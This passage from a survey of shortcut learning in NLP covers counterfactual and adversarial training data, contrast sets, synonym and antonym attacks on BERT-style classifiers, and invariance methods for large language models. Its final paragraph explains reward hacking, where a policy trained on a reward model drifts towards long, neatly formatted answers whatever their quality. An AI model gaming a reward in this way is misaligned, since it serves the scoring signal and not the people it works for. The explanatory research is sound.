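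The length of training matters as well as the number of counterexamples. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept improving until about the tenth, because the model was slower to fit the rare counterexamples. Stopping training when the MNLI score stops rising may therefore leave too little time for the counterexamples to have much effect.

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, tested the effect of the number of counterexamples on artificial data containing a shortcut and a core cue. Each example was a sequence of ten numbers, and the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. The core cue varied in difficulty, from the presence of the number 1 to any number appearing twice in a row. They started with 200,000 sequences, half with both cues and the label 1 and half with neither cue and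 the label 0, so either cue alone could predict every label. They then added up to 100,000 of each of two kinds of counterexample and trained 1,191 small networks without pre-training.

The first kind of counterexample contains only the shortcut and is labeled 0, and the second contains only the core cue and is labeled 1. On average, adding shortcut-only examples made the networks better at shortcut-only test sequences but had no significant effect on sequences with only the core cue. The networks had learned that the shortcut, a 2, does not guarantee the label 1, but had not learned that the core cue does.

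With up to about 2,000 core-only examples, or 1% of the training data, accuracy improved on core-only sequences but stalled or fell on sequences with neither cue. The model may have switched from "no 2 means label 0" to "no 2 means label 1", which still relies on the irrelevant number. This would resemble the reversed shortcut that the predictor learned from worst-case copies in the theoretical example. Accuracy rose on every kind of sequence only with more core-only examples.

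The difficulty of the core cue affected the result more than the proportion of shortcut-only examples did. When the core cue was the number 1, the networks learned the right rule even with 10,000 sequences containing both cues for each shortcut-only one. When it was a repeated number, they stopped using the shortcut at a ratio of one to one but still didn't use the core cue properly unless the data also contained very many core-only examples. Jha and colleagues point out that their networks were small and the task artificial. Pre-training probably makes some core cues easier to extract, which would explain how BERT could learn so much about word order from about 400 inversions.

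Jha and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of counterexample matters when designing pairs. In the toy task, a label-preserving edit that flips the shortcut produces both kinds, because it adds a 2 to a sequence with label 0 and removes the 2 from a sequence with label 1. In entailment data, inversions produce only the first kind, word overlap without entailment. They note that the second kind, entailment without overlap, probably takes human effort to write. Synonym swaps may supply some of it, since replacing words in the second sentence of an entailed pair lowers the overlap and should keep the label. If the pattern in the toy task holds, such swaps would help a model recognise entailments in unfamiliar wording but do little for the HANS pairs that share every word and aren't entailments.

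### Removed, replaced or untouched

The table sorts the results by what happened to the shortcut that the experimenters wanted to remove.

| Training examples | Intended target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Distractors always at the end | Matching words with the question | Replaced by ignoring the last sentence and the usual fake answers |
| Distractors at random places with varied answers | Matching words with the question | Mostly removed for distractors of this type |
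| Small shifts in embeddings | Matching words with the question | Largely untouched |
| Subject–object inversions | Word overlap | Partly removed, perhaps partly replaced by a rule about noun order |
| Subject–object inversions | Runs of words and embedded clauses | Largely untouched |
| One repeated tautology | Overlap and negation | Removed or replaced, since the test can't tell which |
| Comparisons of numbers from 30 to 49 | Errors about quantities | Probably replaced by memorised number pairs |
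| A few core-only sequences | The number 2 | Replaced by the opposite rule about the number 2 |
| Many sequences of both kinds, easy core cue | The number 2 | Removed |

In each replacement, a feature shared by the edits, such as a position, a phrase or a range of numbers, became a new cue. The cue was easy to learn because a program had inserted it in the same form every time. The edits in the second row differed from those in the first by varying these incidental features. In most of the untouched cases, the edits did not change the shortcut.

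Keeping the label did not determine the outcome, since the distractors that failed and those that worked all kept the correct answer. Label-preserving edits are the usual choice in reading-comprehension tests. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) lists 15 methods of making adversarial examples, 11 of which preserve the label.

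### Finding the shortcut first

All of these experiments began with a shortcut that somebody already knew about. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to find shortcuts automatically. Their program works in three steps:

1. List the words that most influence a BERT classifier, judged by how much attention the model pays to them.
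2. Compare the list with one from another dataset for the same task, and keep the words that matter in only one. "Great" should matter everywhere, but "Spielberg" only in film reviews.
3. Replace each remaining word with synonyms, and keep it if the model's accuracy changes noticeably.

In one product review, changing "bread" to "loaf" switched the prediction from negative to positive. Three people then judged whether each word on the list really determined the sentiment. The table gives the share of the top 50 words they confirmed as shortcuts.

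| Dataset | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The kitchen list was easy because it consisted largely of brands and objects, such as "Cuisinart" and "utensils". On film reviews, two-thirds of the final list were still false alarms. The third step probably caused some of them, because it assumes that predictions stay stable when a genuine cue is replaced by a synonym, which was not true in the "Spotless" example.

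Wang and colleagues then hid the confirmed shortcuts during training and tested the models on other types of review. Across six pairs of datasets, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +1.4 points, with an average gain of half a point. Either these words had done little to reduce accuracy on other types of review, or the models learned to rely on other words instead.

A test with a planted shortcut shows how easily a smaller accuracy gap can be misread. An earlier team had removed some biographies of female surgeons and male physicians from a dataset, so that gendered words predicted the profession. The program ranked 9 of the 12 gendered words in its top 50. After training with the shortcuts hidden, the gap in accuracy between men's and women's biographies shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9, but accuracy also fell, from 99.5% to 92.4% for women and from 94.0% to 93.3% for men. Hiding the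 same words in the test as well brought overall accuracy back to 97.3% and the gap back to 4.6 points. The smaller gap therefore seems to come from testing the model on words it had never seen in training, and the model could apparently predict the profession almost as well from the rest of the text.

The program looks mainly for single words, so it would miss both the last-sentence rule and word overlap. Training a model on incomplete inputs can reveal some of these other shortcuts. Ho and colleagues describe a model that saw only the question, without the passage, and scored 91% on a reading task where the best ordinary model scored 93%. This shows that the questions contain a shortcut, but a person still has to identify it before anyone can write pairs that break it.

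### Shortcuts in current models and benchmarks

Large language models may rely on MNLI's quirks even though they usually answer NLI questions without being fine-tuned on it. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026) tested eight of these models by deleting every noun from the sentences and measuring how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. OLMo 3 32B, for example, scored 89.3% on intact MNLI pairs and kept 70% of its advantage over the 33.3% expected from guessing, which corresponds to about 72.5% accuracy without nouns. On the deliberately difficult ANLI examples, it kept only 19% of its advantage.

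The seven models that answered directly kept 36–70% on MNLI and 14–29% on ANLI. The smaller OLMo 3 model kept almost as much on MNLI as the larger one, with less than a quarter of the parameters, so size made little difference. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on both tasks, 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, although it was given only 400 examples of each.

To test whether the models had memorised MNLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new sentence pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. They had other language models write 168 of the second sentences in MNLI's style and 148 under instructions to avoid its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the cue-avoiding ones (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes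 words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept less on the MNLI-style pairs (42–59%) than on the cue-avoiding ones (62–74%). Memorisation can't explain this pattern, because the models had never seen these pairs, but cues in the function words can.

This is weaker evidence of reliance on shortcuts than a HANS score would be. Deleting the nouns removes most of the evidence, and a model that has to answer anyway may fall back on whatever is left. On the intact cue-free pairs, all eight models scored between 93% and 98%, so they could draw the inference without a cue. The experiment shows that a model can still score well on MNLI by using cues known since 2018, so a higher MNLI score after adversarial training is as hard to interpret for these models as it was for BERT. It doesn't show what the models would do if a cue conflicted with the evidence, and none of the large models was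 trained on counterexamples.

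## Pairs whose label changes, and the risk of ignoring too much

A model can resist every synonym swap by ignoring small edits, but it will then keep its answer when a small edit changes the correct one. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) show BERT both changing its answer when it should keep it and keeping its answer when it should change it, on the same MNLI pair. The first sentence says that employers are still driving, and the second says that employers "have continued to operate motor vehicles". BERT gave "entailment" a probability of 99.3%. Replacing words with near-synonyms, such as "continued" with "incessant", changed its answer to "neutral". When "Employers" was replaced with "employee" in the second sentence, BERT still answered "entailment", with a probability of 99.5%, although the first sentence says nothing about employees driving.

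The second mistake is excessive invariance, which occurs when the correct label of an edited text *x′* is no longer *y* but the model still predicts *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) = *y*. Jia and Liang call this failure "overstability". Synonym attacks cannot find it because they are designed on the assumption that every edit keeps the label, so they count an unchanged prediction as correct.

### Why resisting one error can cause the other

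Adversarial training needs a measure of how far an edit moves an input, and a limit within which the label is assumed to stay the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that simple measures are unsuited to this task. A suitable measure would place every input with the same label as *x* closer to *x* than any input with a different label. Counting changed words does not do this. "The acting was good" is one word away from "The acting was bad" but three words away from "The performances were excellent", so a limit wide enough to include the harmless paraphrase also includes the reversal. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a suitable measure is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could label a new input by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

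They demonstrated the problem on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which models could resist fairly large changes. A program changed a few pixels in each of 100 digits, and 40 people labelled a mix of edited and unedited images. For 55 of the 100 edited images, at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label. On the images that people relabelled, an ordinary network gave the new label 80% of the time, compared with 27% to 58% for five networks designed to resist attacks.

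Another network was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct prediction on 87% of test images when each pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the network's predictions matched the human labels for only 12% of the edited images. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the old answer even for images that now showed a different digit. Certified training on text has the same problem when its list of substitutes includes words that change the correct label.

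Ordinary test scores may not reveal this problem. Tramèr and colleagues describe a task in which one feature, always −0.5 or 0.5, determines the correct label. A second feature, −1 or 1, is almost unrelated to the label in general but nearly always matches it in a cleaned-up dataset. An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second. A model that relies entirely on the second feature, which is a shortcut, therefore looks both accurate and robust on this dataset.

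### Synonym training and antonyms

Chen and colleagues tested for the same trade-off in text. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER, which replaces words at random with synonyms from a list throughout training, without searching for the most damaging replacements. They then attacked the models with synonyms and with antonyms. The synonym attack could replace many words and succeeded if the prediction changed. The antonym attack replaced one word with its opposite and succeeded if the prediction stayed the same.

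The tasks were MNLI and Quora Question Pairs, in which a model decides whether two questions are duplicates. The antonym attack excluded neutral MNLI pairs and non-duplicate question pairs because an antonym might not change their labels. Each cell below gives the success rates of the synonym and antonym attacks, in that order.

| Training | MNLI, BERT | MNLI, RoBERTa | Questions, BERT | Questions, RoBERTa |
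|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% / 57.5% | 30.9% / 55.9% | 21.2% / 44.9% | 18.9% / 40.5% |
| A2T | 21.7% / 56.5% | 19.8% / 56.8% | 14.7% / 36.3% | 13.0% / 42.4% |
| SAFER | 10.6% / 63.3% | 10.0% / 67.2% | 4.8% / 50.1% | 4.9% / 46.1% |
| Balanced (triplet version) | 25.7% / 34.3% | 27.5% / 33.0% | 15.7% / 16.2% | 16.9% / 13.0% |

SAFER cut the success rate of synonym attacks by more than two-thirds but raised the success rate of antonym attacks by 5 to 11 points. Accuracy on unedited text barely changed in three of the four cases and fell by 1.6 points for RoBERTa on MNLI, so a standard test would have shown little of either effect. Smaller training batches strengthened the effects on both kinds of attack.

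The evidence for a general trade-off is weaker. Chen and colleagues describe both SAFER and A2T as leaving models more vulnerable to antonyms, but A2T changed the antonym rate by only about a point on MNLI and lowered it by almost nine points for BERT on the question pairs. When the attack added or removed a negation instead of swapping an antonym, SAFER made models more vulnerable on the question pairs but not significantly so on MNLI. The substitution lists may also have contributed to the vulnerability. Chen and colleagues took the synonyms from neighbours in GloVe, a set of ordinary word embeddings, so the lists may have included some antonyms, which would have trained the models directly to ignore a change of meaning.

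The last row of the table shows their remedy, balanced adversarial training. It pulls the model's internal representation of a text towards that of a synonym copy and pushes it away from that of an antonym copy. The triplet version adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

max(0, *d*(*x*, *x*ₛ) + *m* − *d*(*x*, *x*ₐ)).

Here *d* is the distance between two representations, *x*ₛ is the synonym copy, *x*ₐ is the antonym copy and *m* is a margin. With a margin of 1, a synonym copy at distance 0.2 and an antonym copy at distance 0.5 give a penalty of 0.7. On MNLI, training with this penalty cut BERT's antonym rate from 57.5% to 34.3% without lowering accuracy, but lost more than half of SAFER's protection against synonyms. Training and testing used the same kind of antonym swap, so the gain may not extend to other edits that change the label.

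### The same edits with the old label and the new one

In a version of the earlier worked example with a weaker shortcut, the core cue still agrees with the label 80% of the time in every environment, but the shortcut agrees only 70% of the time in the training environment, 50% in the neutral one and 30% in the reversed one. The best predictor already follows the core cue and scores 80% in all three.

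A program then adds a copy of every text with the core cue flipped, but wrongly keeps the original label. The core cue now agrees with the label in 80% of the originals and 20% of the copies, or 50% overall, so it carries no information about the label. The shortcut still agrees 70% of the time, so the best predictor now uses the shortcut instead.

| Training texts | Core cue agrees | Shortcut agrees | Accuracy, training environment | Accuracy, neutral | Accuracy, reversed |
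|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 80% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Originals and copies with the core cue flipped and the old label | 50% | 70% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Originals and the same copies with the label corrected | 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

As in the earlier case with 30% faulty copies, this can happen even when most edits are sound. The damaged predictor would also appear perfectly robust when tested with the program that damaged it, because flipping the core cue never changes its answer.

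The last row uses the same texts but corrects the copies' labels, so each original and its copy form a label-changing pair. The shortcut agrees with the label in 70% of the originals. The edit changes the label but not the shortcut, so they agree in 30% of the copies and 50% of the combined data. The editor has to know what the correct label depends on but doesn't have to identify the shortcut, because any feature left unchanged appears equally often with both labels.

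### Reviews and inference items revised by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired crowdworkers to make such pairs by revising 2,440 IMDB reviews to reverse their verdict, keeping the text coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others added sarcastic quotation marks or changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned 65 cents for it.

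Kaushik and colleagues then trained models on original reviews, revised reviews, or both. The linear model in the table is a support vector machine that weights individual words. Each cell gives accuracy on original test reviews, then on revised ones.

| Training reviews | Linear model | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% / 51.0% | 79.3% / 55.7% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% / 91.2% | 62.5% / 89.1% | 80.4% / 90.8% |
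| Both, 3,400 in all | 83.7% / 87.3% | 81.5% / 92.0% | 88.5% / 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 59.6% | 90.2% / 86.1% |

The linear model's word weights show why it did so badly on the other kind of review. It had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of criticism. The workers had no reason to change a film's genre, so in the combined data these words appeared equally often in positive and negative reviews and no longer helped predict the label. BERT's performance dropped much less in the cross-tests, perhaps because its pre-training had included text in which such links did not hold.

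The same workers revised the training and test reviews under the same instructions, so some of the gain on the revised test reviews could come from familiarity with the editing style. BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time. Results on other sources are therefore better evidence. Training BERT on the combined set instead of 3,400 original reviews raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp. The combined set did better in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of model and these three sources. These gains are much larger than those from A2T, although the training sets were also much smaller.

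For NLI, workers separately revised each sentence of an SNLI pair to fit each of the other two labels, so every original pair gained four revised versions. This gave about 8,300 training examples in all. The same second sentence now appears with all three labels, which makes it harder for a model to use the known shortcut of guessing the label from that sentence alone. An LSTM that saw only second sentences scored 60.2% on ordinary SNLI after training on 8,300 original examples, but 44.0% after training on the combined set. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.7%.

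BERT, which was given both sentences, scored 64.6% on pairs with a revised first sentence after training on the combined set, compared with 44.6% after training on the same number of original examples. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI was lower with the combined set, at 73.5% compared with 77.8%. Training on the full SNLI set of about 500,000 pairs gave only 54.3% on pairs with a revised first sentence.

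### Contrast sets

Label-changing edits can also be used only for testing. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked researchers who knew a dataset well to make small edits to its test examples, usually changing the correct answer. An original example and its edited versions form a contrast set. The researchers made their edits without checking whether a model failed on them, so contrast sets, unlike adversarial examples, are not selected for one model's weaknesses.

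The main measure is consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every member right. A model that ignores the edit in a label-changing pair gets one of the two examples right, so its accuracy is 50% but its consistency is zero. The table shows results on four of the ten datasets for models that were at or near the state of the art at the time.

| Task | Score on original test | Score on edited examples | Consistency |
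|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB sentiment | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP: counting and arithmetic over a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Parsing: what a prepositional phrase modifies | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

In the parsing test, "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". A parser that picked one of these attachments at random for each sentence would get both sentences right a quarter of the time. The tested parser did worse because its choice tended to depend on the words around "with" and not on what followed.

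Most edited examples were not much harder for people than the originals. On IMDB, human accuracy was 94.3% on original reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, although on one question-answering dataset it fell by 6.8 points. Consistency is not comparable across datasets, since BoolQ's sets average about five edited examples and IMDB's have one. A low score shows that a model ignores something it should use. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a high score shows only that the model handled the edits somebody thought of.

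Contrast sets were deliberately kept out of training, because a model trained on them could learn the habits of the people who wrote the edits. Much of the criticism of training on label-changing pairs concerns this problem.

### Why revised data has not always helped

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared revised data with an equal amount of ordinary data. They trained RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 examples from Kaushik and colleagues, on the 1,700 originals among those examples, and on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. Training on the full Kaushik set gave better results on MNLI than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the ordinary samples. It gave worse results than either on MNLI pairs with "and false is not true" added to the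 second sentence. All the models scored below 3% on adversarial examples from HANS, so the revisions did not help with the word-overlap shortcut either.

Minimally edited examples also repeat most of the original text. The revised data contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary sample of the same size. Huang and colleagues see no obvious value in paying for edits as training data if editing an example takes a worker as long as writing a new one.

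Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation that follows from the worked example. Every feature an editor leaves alone, including other core cues, loses its link to the label. Suppose a text has three independent core cues, each right 80% of the time. A majority vote among them is right 89.6% of the time in every environment. If editors always flip the first cue and the label but leave the other cues unchanged, those two match the label in 80% of the originals and 20% of the copies. They become uninformative, which leaves only the first cue, and accuracy falls to 80%.

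In one example, a picture shows a woman's two children eating pizza. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence turns an entailment into a contradiction. Changing "two children" to "three children" does the same, but training a model only on edits to verbs doesn't teach it to check the number.

Joshi and He analysed a linear model in which the shortcut is as strong as all the core cues together. Let *a* be the edited cues' share of the core signal, measured by squared strength. They compared each trained model's output with that of an ideal model that ignores the shortcut, on test data where the shortcut is unrelated to the label. Solving the model from their stated assumptions gives an average squared error of

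(1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*)) with label-changing pairs, and 1/6 without them.

The pairs therefore make the model worse when *a* is below one half. Joshi and He state a higher threshold, about 0.77. With either threshold, edits must cover a large part of what determines the label to do better than no edits.

To check this on real data, they sorted the revisions by type and trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 SNLI examples. The table compares ordinary examples with label-changing pairs of a single type.

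| Training examples | Tested on replaced words | Tested on insertions | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on one type of edit improved performance on that type and worsened it on the others. Transfer between types was better on BoolQ, where training on replaced words raised accuracy on changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%. With the amount of SNLI data fixed, accuracy on MNLI rose as the training set covered more types of edit.

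The effect of revised data also depended on the amount of data and the model. Models trained on revised SNLI data did better on MNLI than those trained on ordinary data up to about 2,000 examples, but worse beyond that. In a comparison of two pre-trained models, BERT scored 60.2% with revised data and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with it and 73.8% without. A stronger pre-trained model may already learn varied core cues from ordinary examples, and training on narrow edits may then teach it to ignore some of them.

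The workers' habits also strengthened an old shortcut, because negation predicted "contradiction" even better in the revised data than in the originals. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, models trained on revised data were 55.7% accurate, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data. The models used a regularity in the edits as a cue, as they did when distractor sentences always came last. This probably explains the poor result Huang and colleagues found on added negations.

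### More varied and machine-written pairs

If narrow edits are the problem, wider ones should help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) no longer required edits to be minimal. They steered a language model towards the opposite sentiment while requiring the new text to stay similar to the original, which allowed larger and more natural changes. Training on the results improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new sources, and in some settings worked better than training on pairs written by people.

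Larger models made it practical to generate pairs in bulk and filter them. *COFFEQA* (2026) describes DISCO, a 2023 method in which a large language model writes the edits, a second model trained for the task discards bad ones, and a smaller model trains on the rest. Filtering also seems to matter in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which studies opinions about particular aspects of a product or service. Accuracy on counterfactual test pairs was 62.8% with the original data, 68.7% after adding edits from a simple prompt, and 74.6% after adding validated edits. The validated edits raised standard accuracy only from 87.2% to 88.4%, so the largest gain was on the test that most resembled the added data.

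Results on NLI remain mixed. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) trained models on pairs written by language models and tested them on counterfactuals annotated by people. On SIB200, a multilingual topic-classification dataset, the pairs generally helped. On XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI, they consistently made models less robust in English, although training on several languages together helped in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

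Language models still have difficulty making edits that change the label. *iFlip* (2026) gives the model feedback over several rounds, which on average nearly doubled the rate of successful label changes compared with methods that edit once. A higher success rate doesn't guarantee more varied edits, and a model that always made the same easy edit would reproduce the crowdworkers' problem on a larger scale.

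### Which features a model should ignore

Choosing which edits to make requires deciding which features should affect the answer. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a rule that avoids judging each word separately. They argue that in a language-understanding task, no single word should predict the label, because context can reverse its effect, so all correlations between single words and labels are spurious. For example, "amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone.

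The rule gives a simple statistical test. If a word appears in *n* texts, a share *p̂* of them have a given label, and the expected share is *p*₀, then

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

With two balanced labels, a word that appears with one label in 60% of 100 texts has a *z* of 2. A word that appears with one label in only 52% of 10,000 texts has a *z* of 4, so a large dataset can contain strong evidence of many slight biases. On SNLI, the test flagged far more words than just the familiar negations. Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the biases. If annotators discard a share *r* of the examples that pair a word with one of the two labels, the word will appear with the other label with probability 1/(2 − *r*), however many examples they collect. If they discard half, that probability is 67%.

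Gardner and colleagues also advise editors to change the label half the time for each feature, which under strong independence assumptions leaves the edited texts free of correlations between single words and the label. In the BoolQ contrast sets, 43% of edits changed the label for the median word, and nearly all the detectable correlations disappeared. Every IMDB edit changed the label, and the correlations remained about as strong as before. This result applies only to the edited texts. Kaushik and colleagues trained on originals and revisions together, where opposite correlations can cancel, as they do in the worked example.

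Eisenstein objects that correlation is the wrong test for what a model should ignore. Suppose reviewers write "was delicious" or "wasn't disgusting" to praise food, and "was disgusting" or "wasn't delicious" to criticise it. If 10% of both kinds of review use the negated form, "delicious" appears in favourable reviews 90% of the time. This correlation arises because people use negation less often than plain statement, not because anyone has introduced a bias. To make every word uninformative, half of all praise and half of all criticism would have to use the negated form. Real language almost never meets this condition, so a model that had to ignore every word correlated with the label would ignore nearly all of them.

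Eisenstein would instead target features that correlate with the label but can change without affecting it, such as an actor's name in a film review. As with "pizza" and "amazing", telling these features apart from core cues takes knowledge of the task, so a list of correlated words isn't enough to decide which features to ignore.

Negation in NLI is harder to classify because it is both correlated with the label and necessary to it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* gives an example in which a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" in the first sentence and "will not grow" in the second. The second sentence contradicts the first, but removing "not" removes the contradiction. The correlation between negation and contradiction comes partly from annotators' habits and partly from what negation means. The paper therefore distinguishes necessity from sufficiency.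 A feature is necessary to the extent that changing it would change the label, and sufficient to the extent that adding it would produce the label. A director's name is neither. "Not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, so a model has to use it together with the words around it.

The distinction also complicates testing. An experimenter can swap a director's name and check that the prediction stays the same, but swapping "not" for another word should often change it. The experimenter can instead keep the feature and vary its context, but the new context may make the task harder for other reasons. RoBERTa-large, trained on MNLI, correctly labelled 93.6% of the MNLI pairs that have high word overlap but no entailment, and 56.2% of such pairs from HANS. HANS also tests constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives, so the model's lower score on HANS does not measure reliance on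 overlap alone.

A training set for negation would need both pairs that keep the label and pairs that change it. Adding "and false is not true" to a sentence keeps the label, while deleting "not" from "The differential will not grow" changes it. A model trained only on the first kind could learn to ignore negation, and one trained only on the second could learn that negation alone determines the label.

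## Experiments on large language models and reward models

Unlike a classifier, which has one correct answer to preserve across a pair, a model that writes text can give many good answers to the same prompt. Two good summaries of an article, for example, may share few sentences. Training the model to write identical words for a prompt and its reworded copy would penalise harmless variation, while comparing the answers only as wholes could miss a changed name or number. Researchers have therefore matched other properties across the pair, such as the probability of each next word, the meaning of each part of the answer, or the score a second model gives the answer.

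The aim is still to make models invariant to edits that should not matter, such as rewording a question, changing the style of an answer or adding a user's opinion. *Position* (2026) treats a model's tendency to agree with the user as a failure of this invariance.

### Training on reworded prompts

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, compare summaries piece by piece. During training they run the model on a reference summary twice, once with the original article and once with an edited copy. They split the summary into segments at its punctuation, match the segments across the two runs, and measure how far the model's internal representation of each one moves. If there are *U* segments and segment *u* moves by *d*ᵤ, training adds the penalty

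(1/*U*) Σ *d*ᵤ + (1/*β*) log Σ exp(*βd*ᵤ).

The first term is the average movement. The second term is close to the largest single movement when *β* is large. If four segments move by 0.02 and a fifth by 0.5, the average is 0.12, but with *β* = 10 the second term is 0.50. One badly altered conclusion therefore adds a large penalty even if the rest of the summary is stable.

Li and colleagues trained BART-base, T5-base and the much larger Mistral-7B on news and biomedical articles. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and penalised large LoRA updates. The edits to the articles were typos with deleted words, synonyms, and paraphrases. The table shows how much the meaning of a summary changed after an edit to the article, on an automatic measure where 0 means no change. SMART is the consistency method described earlier, and R3F is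 Aghajanyan and colleagues' version with random noise.

| Model | Trained on → tested on | R3F | SMART | Segment method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | CNN/DailyMail → same | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| BART-base | XSum → same | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| T5-base | PubMed → same | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | PubMed → same | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| BART-base | CNN/DailyMail → PubMed | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
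| BART-base | XSum → CNN/DailyMail | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

The segment method clearly helped when BART moved to a new dataset, but on Mistral-7B it did worse than the other two methods. The T5-base result is hard to interpret. With the segment method, typos in the article changed only about 8% of the words in the summaries, but the summaries' overlap with the reference fell by 32%, compared with 5% for SMART. The measure in the table also does not assess the quality of the summaries. The tests used the same kinds of edit as the training. Li and colleagues did not separate the effect of the segment penalty from that of the penalty on LoRA updates.

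Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, found a remedy that needs fewer resources. Random edits often shift a model's outputs in a consistent direction, and a small correction can partly undo the shift. Suppose a model answers "yes" when a score is above zero, and typos lower the score by 1.5 on average. A question with a score of 1 drops to −0.5 and gets the wrong answer, and adding 1.5 back restores the right one. But the correction also raises the scores of clean prompts, so some that should get "no" may now get "yes". To limit these errors, Zhou and colleagues used linear regression to predict the shift from the model's internal features. The regression needs clean and edited prompts but no labels.

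The experiments tested the correction on the base versions of three open models. They used only classification tasks that the model did well on and where edits caused a noticeable loss, so the losses below describe vulnerable tasks. Format edits change the template around a question, and text edits add typos, invisible characters or markup. All figures are averages across tasks.

| Model | Edits | Accuracy lost to edits | Share of the loss recovered | Change on clean prompts |
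|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Format | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Format | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Format | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Text | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Text | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Text | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

The gains extended to test formats absent from the data used to fit the correction, but not to a new kind of edit. Judging by these averages, about half of all prompts to Llama would need to contain text edits before the gain outweighed the loss on clean prompts. The approach also worked on written answers when Zhou and colleagues applied it inside the model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, text edits lowered Qwen's score by 34.3 points, and a correction in layer 8 recovered 69% of that loss. The same correction in layer 32 lowered the score further.

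Ordinary fine-tuning on varied prompts is less dependable. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison across 52 tasks, in which Seleznyov and colleagues found that LoRA training did not consistently improve robustness, even with reworded prompts added.

Neither set of experiments included a known shortcut, so neither shows whether reliance on shortcuts fell. In *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) list sensitivity to rewording separately from failure on new distributions. They attribute the second problem to spurious correlations, but expect the two problems to interact.

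### Reward models and paraphrases

A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train another model, called the policy, to write answers that score highly. The reward model learns from answers that people or other models have rated or compared. If longer or more neatly formatted answers were usually rated higher, it may learn to reward length or formatting, and training then pushes the policy towards long, neat answers whether or not they are better, which researchers call reward hacking.

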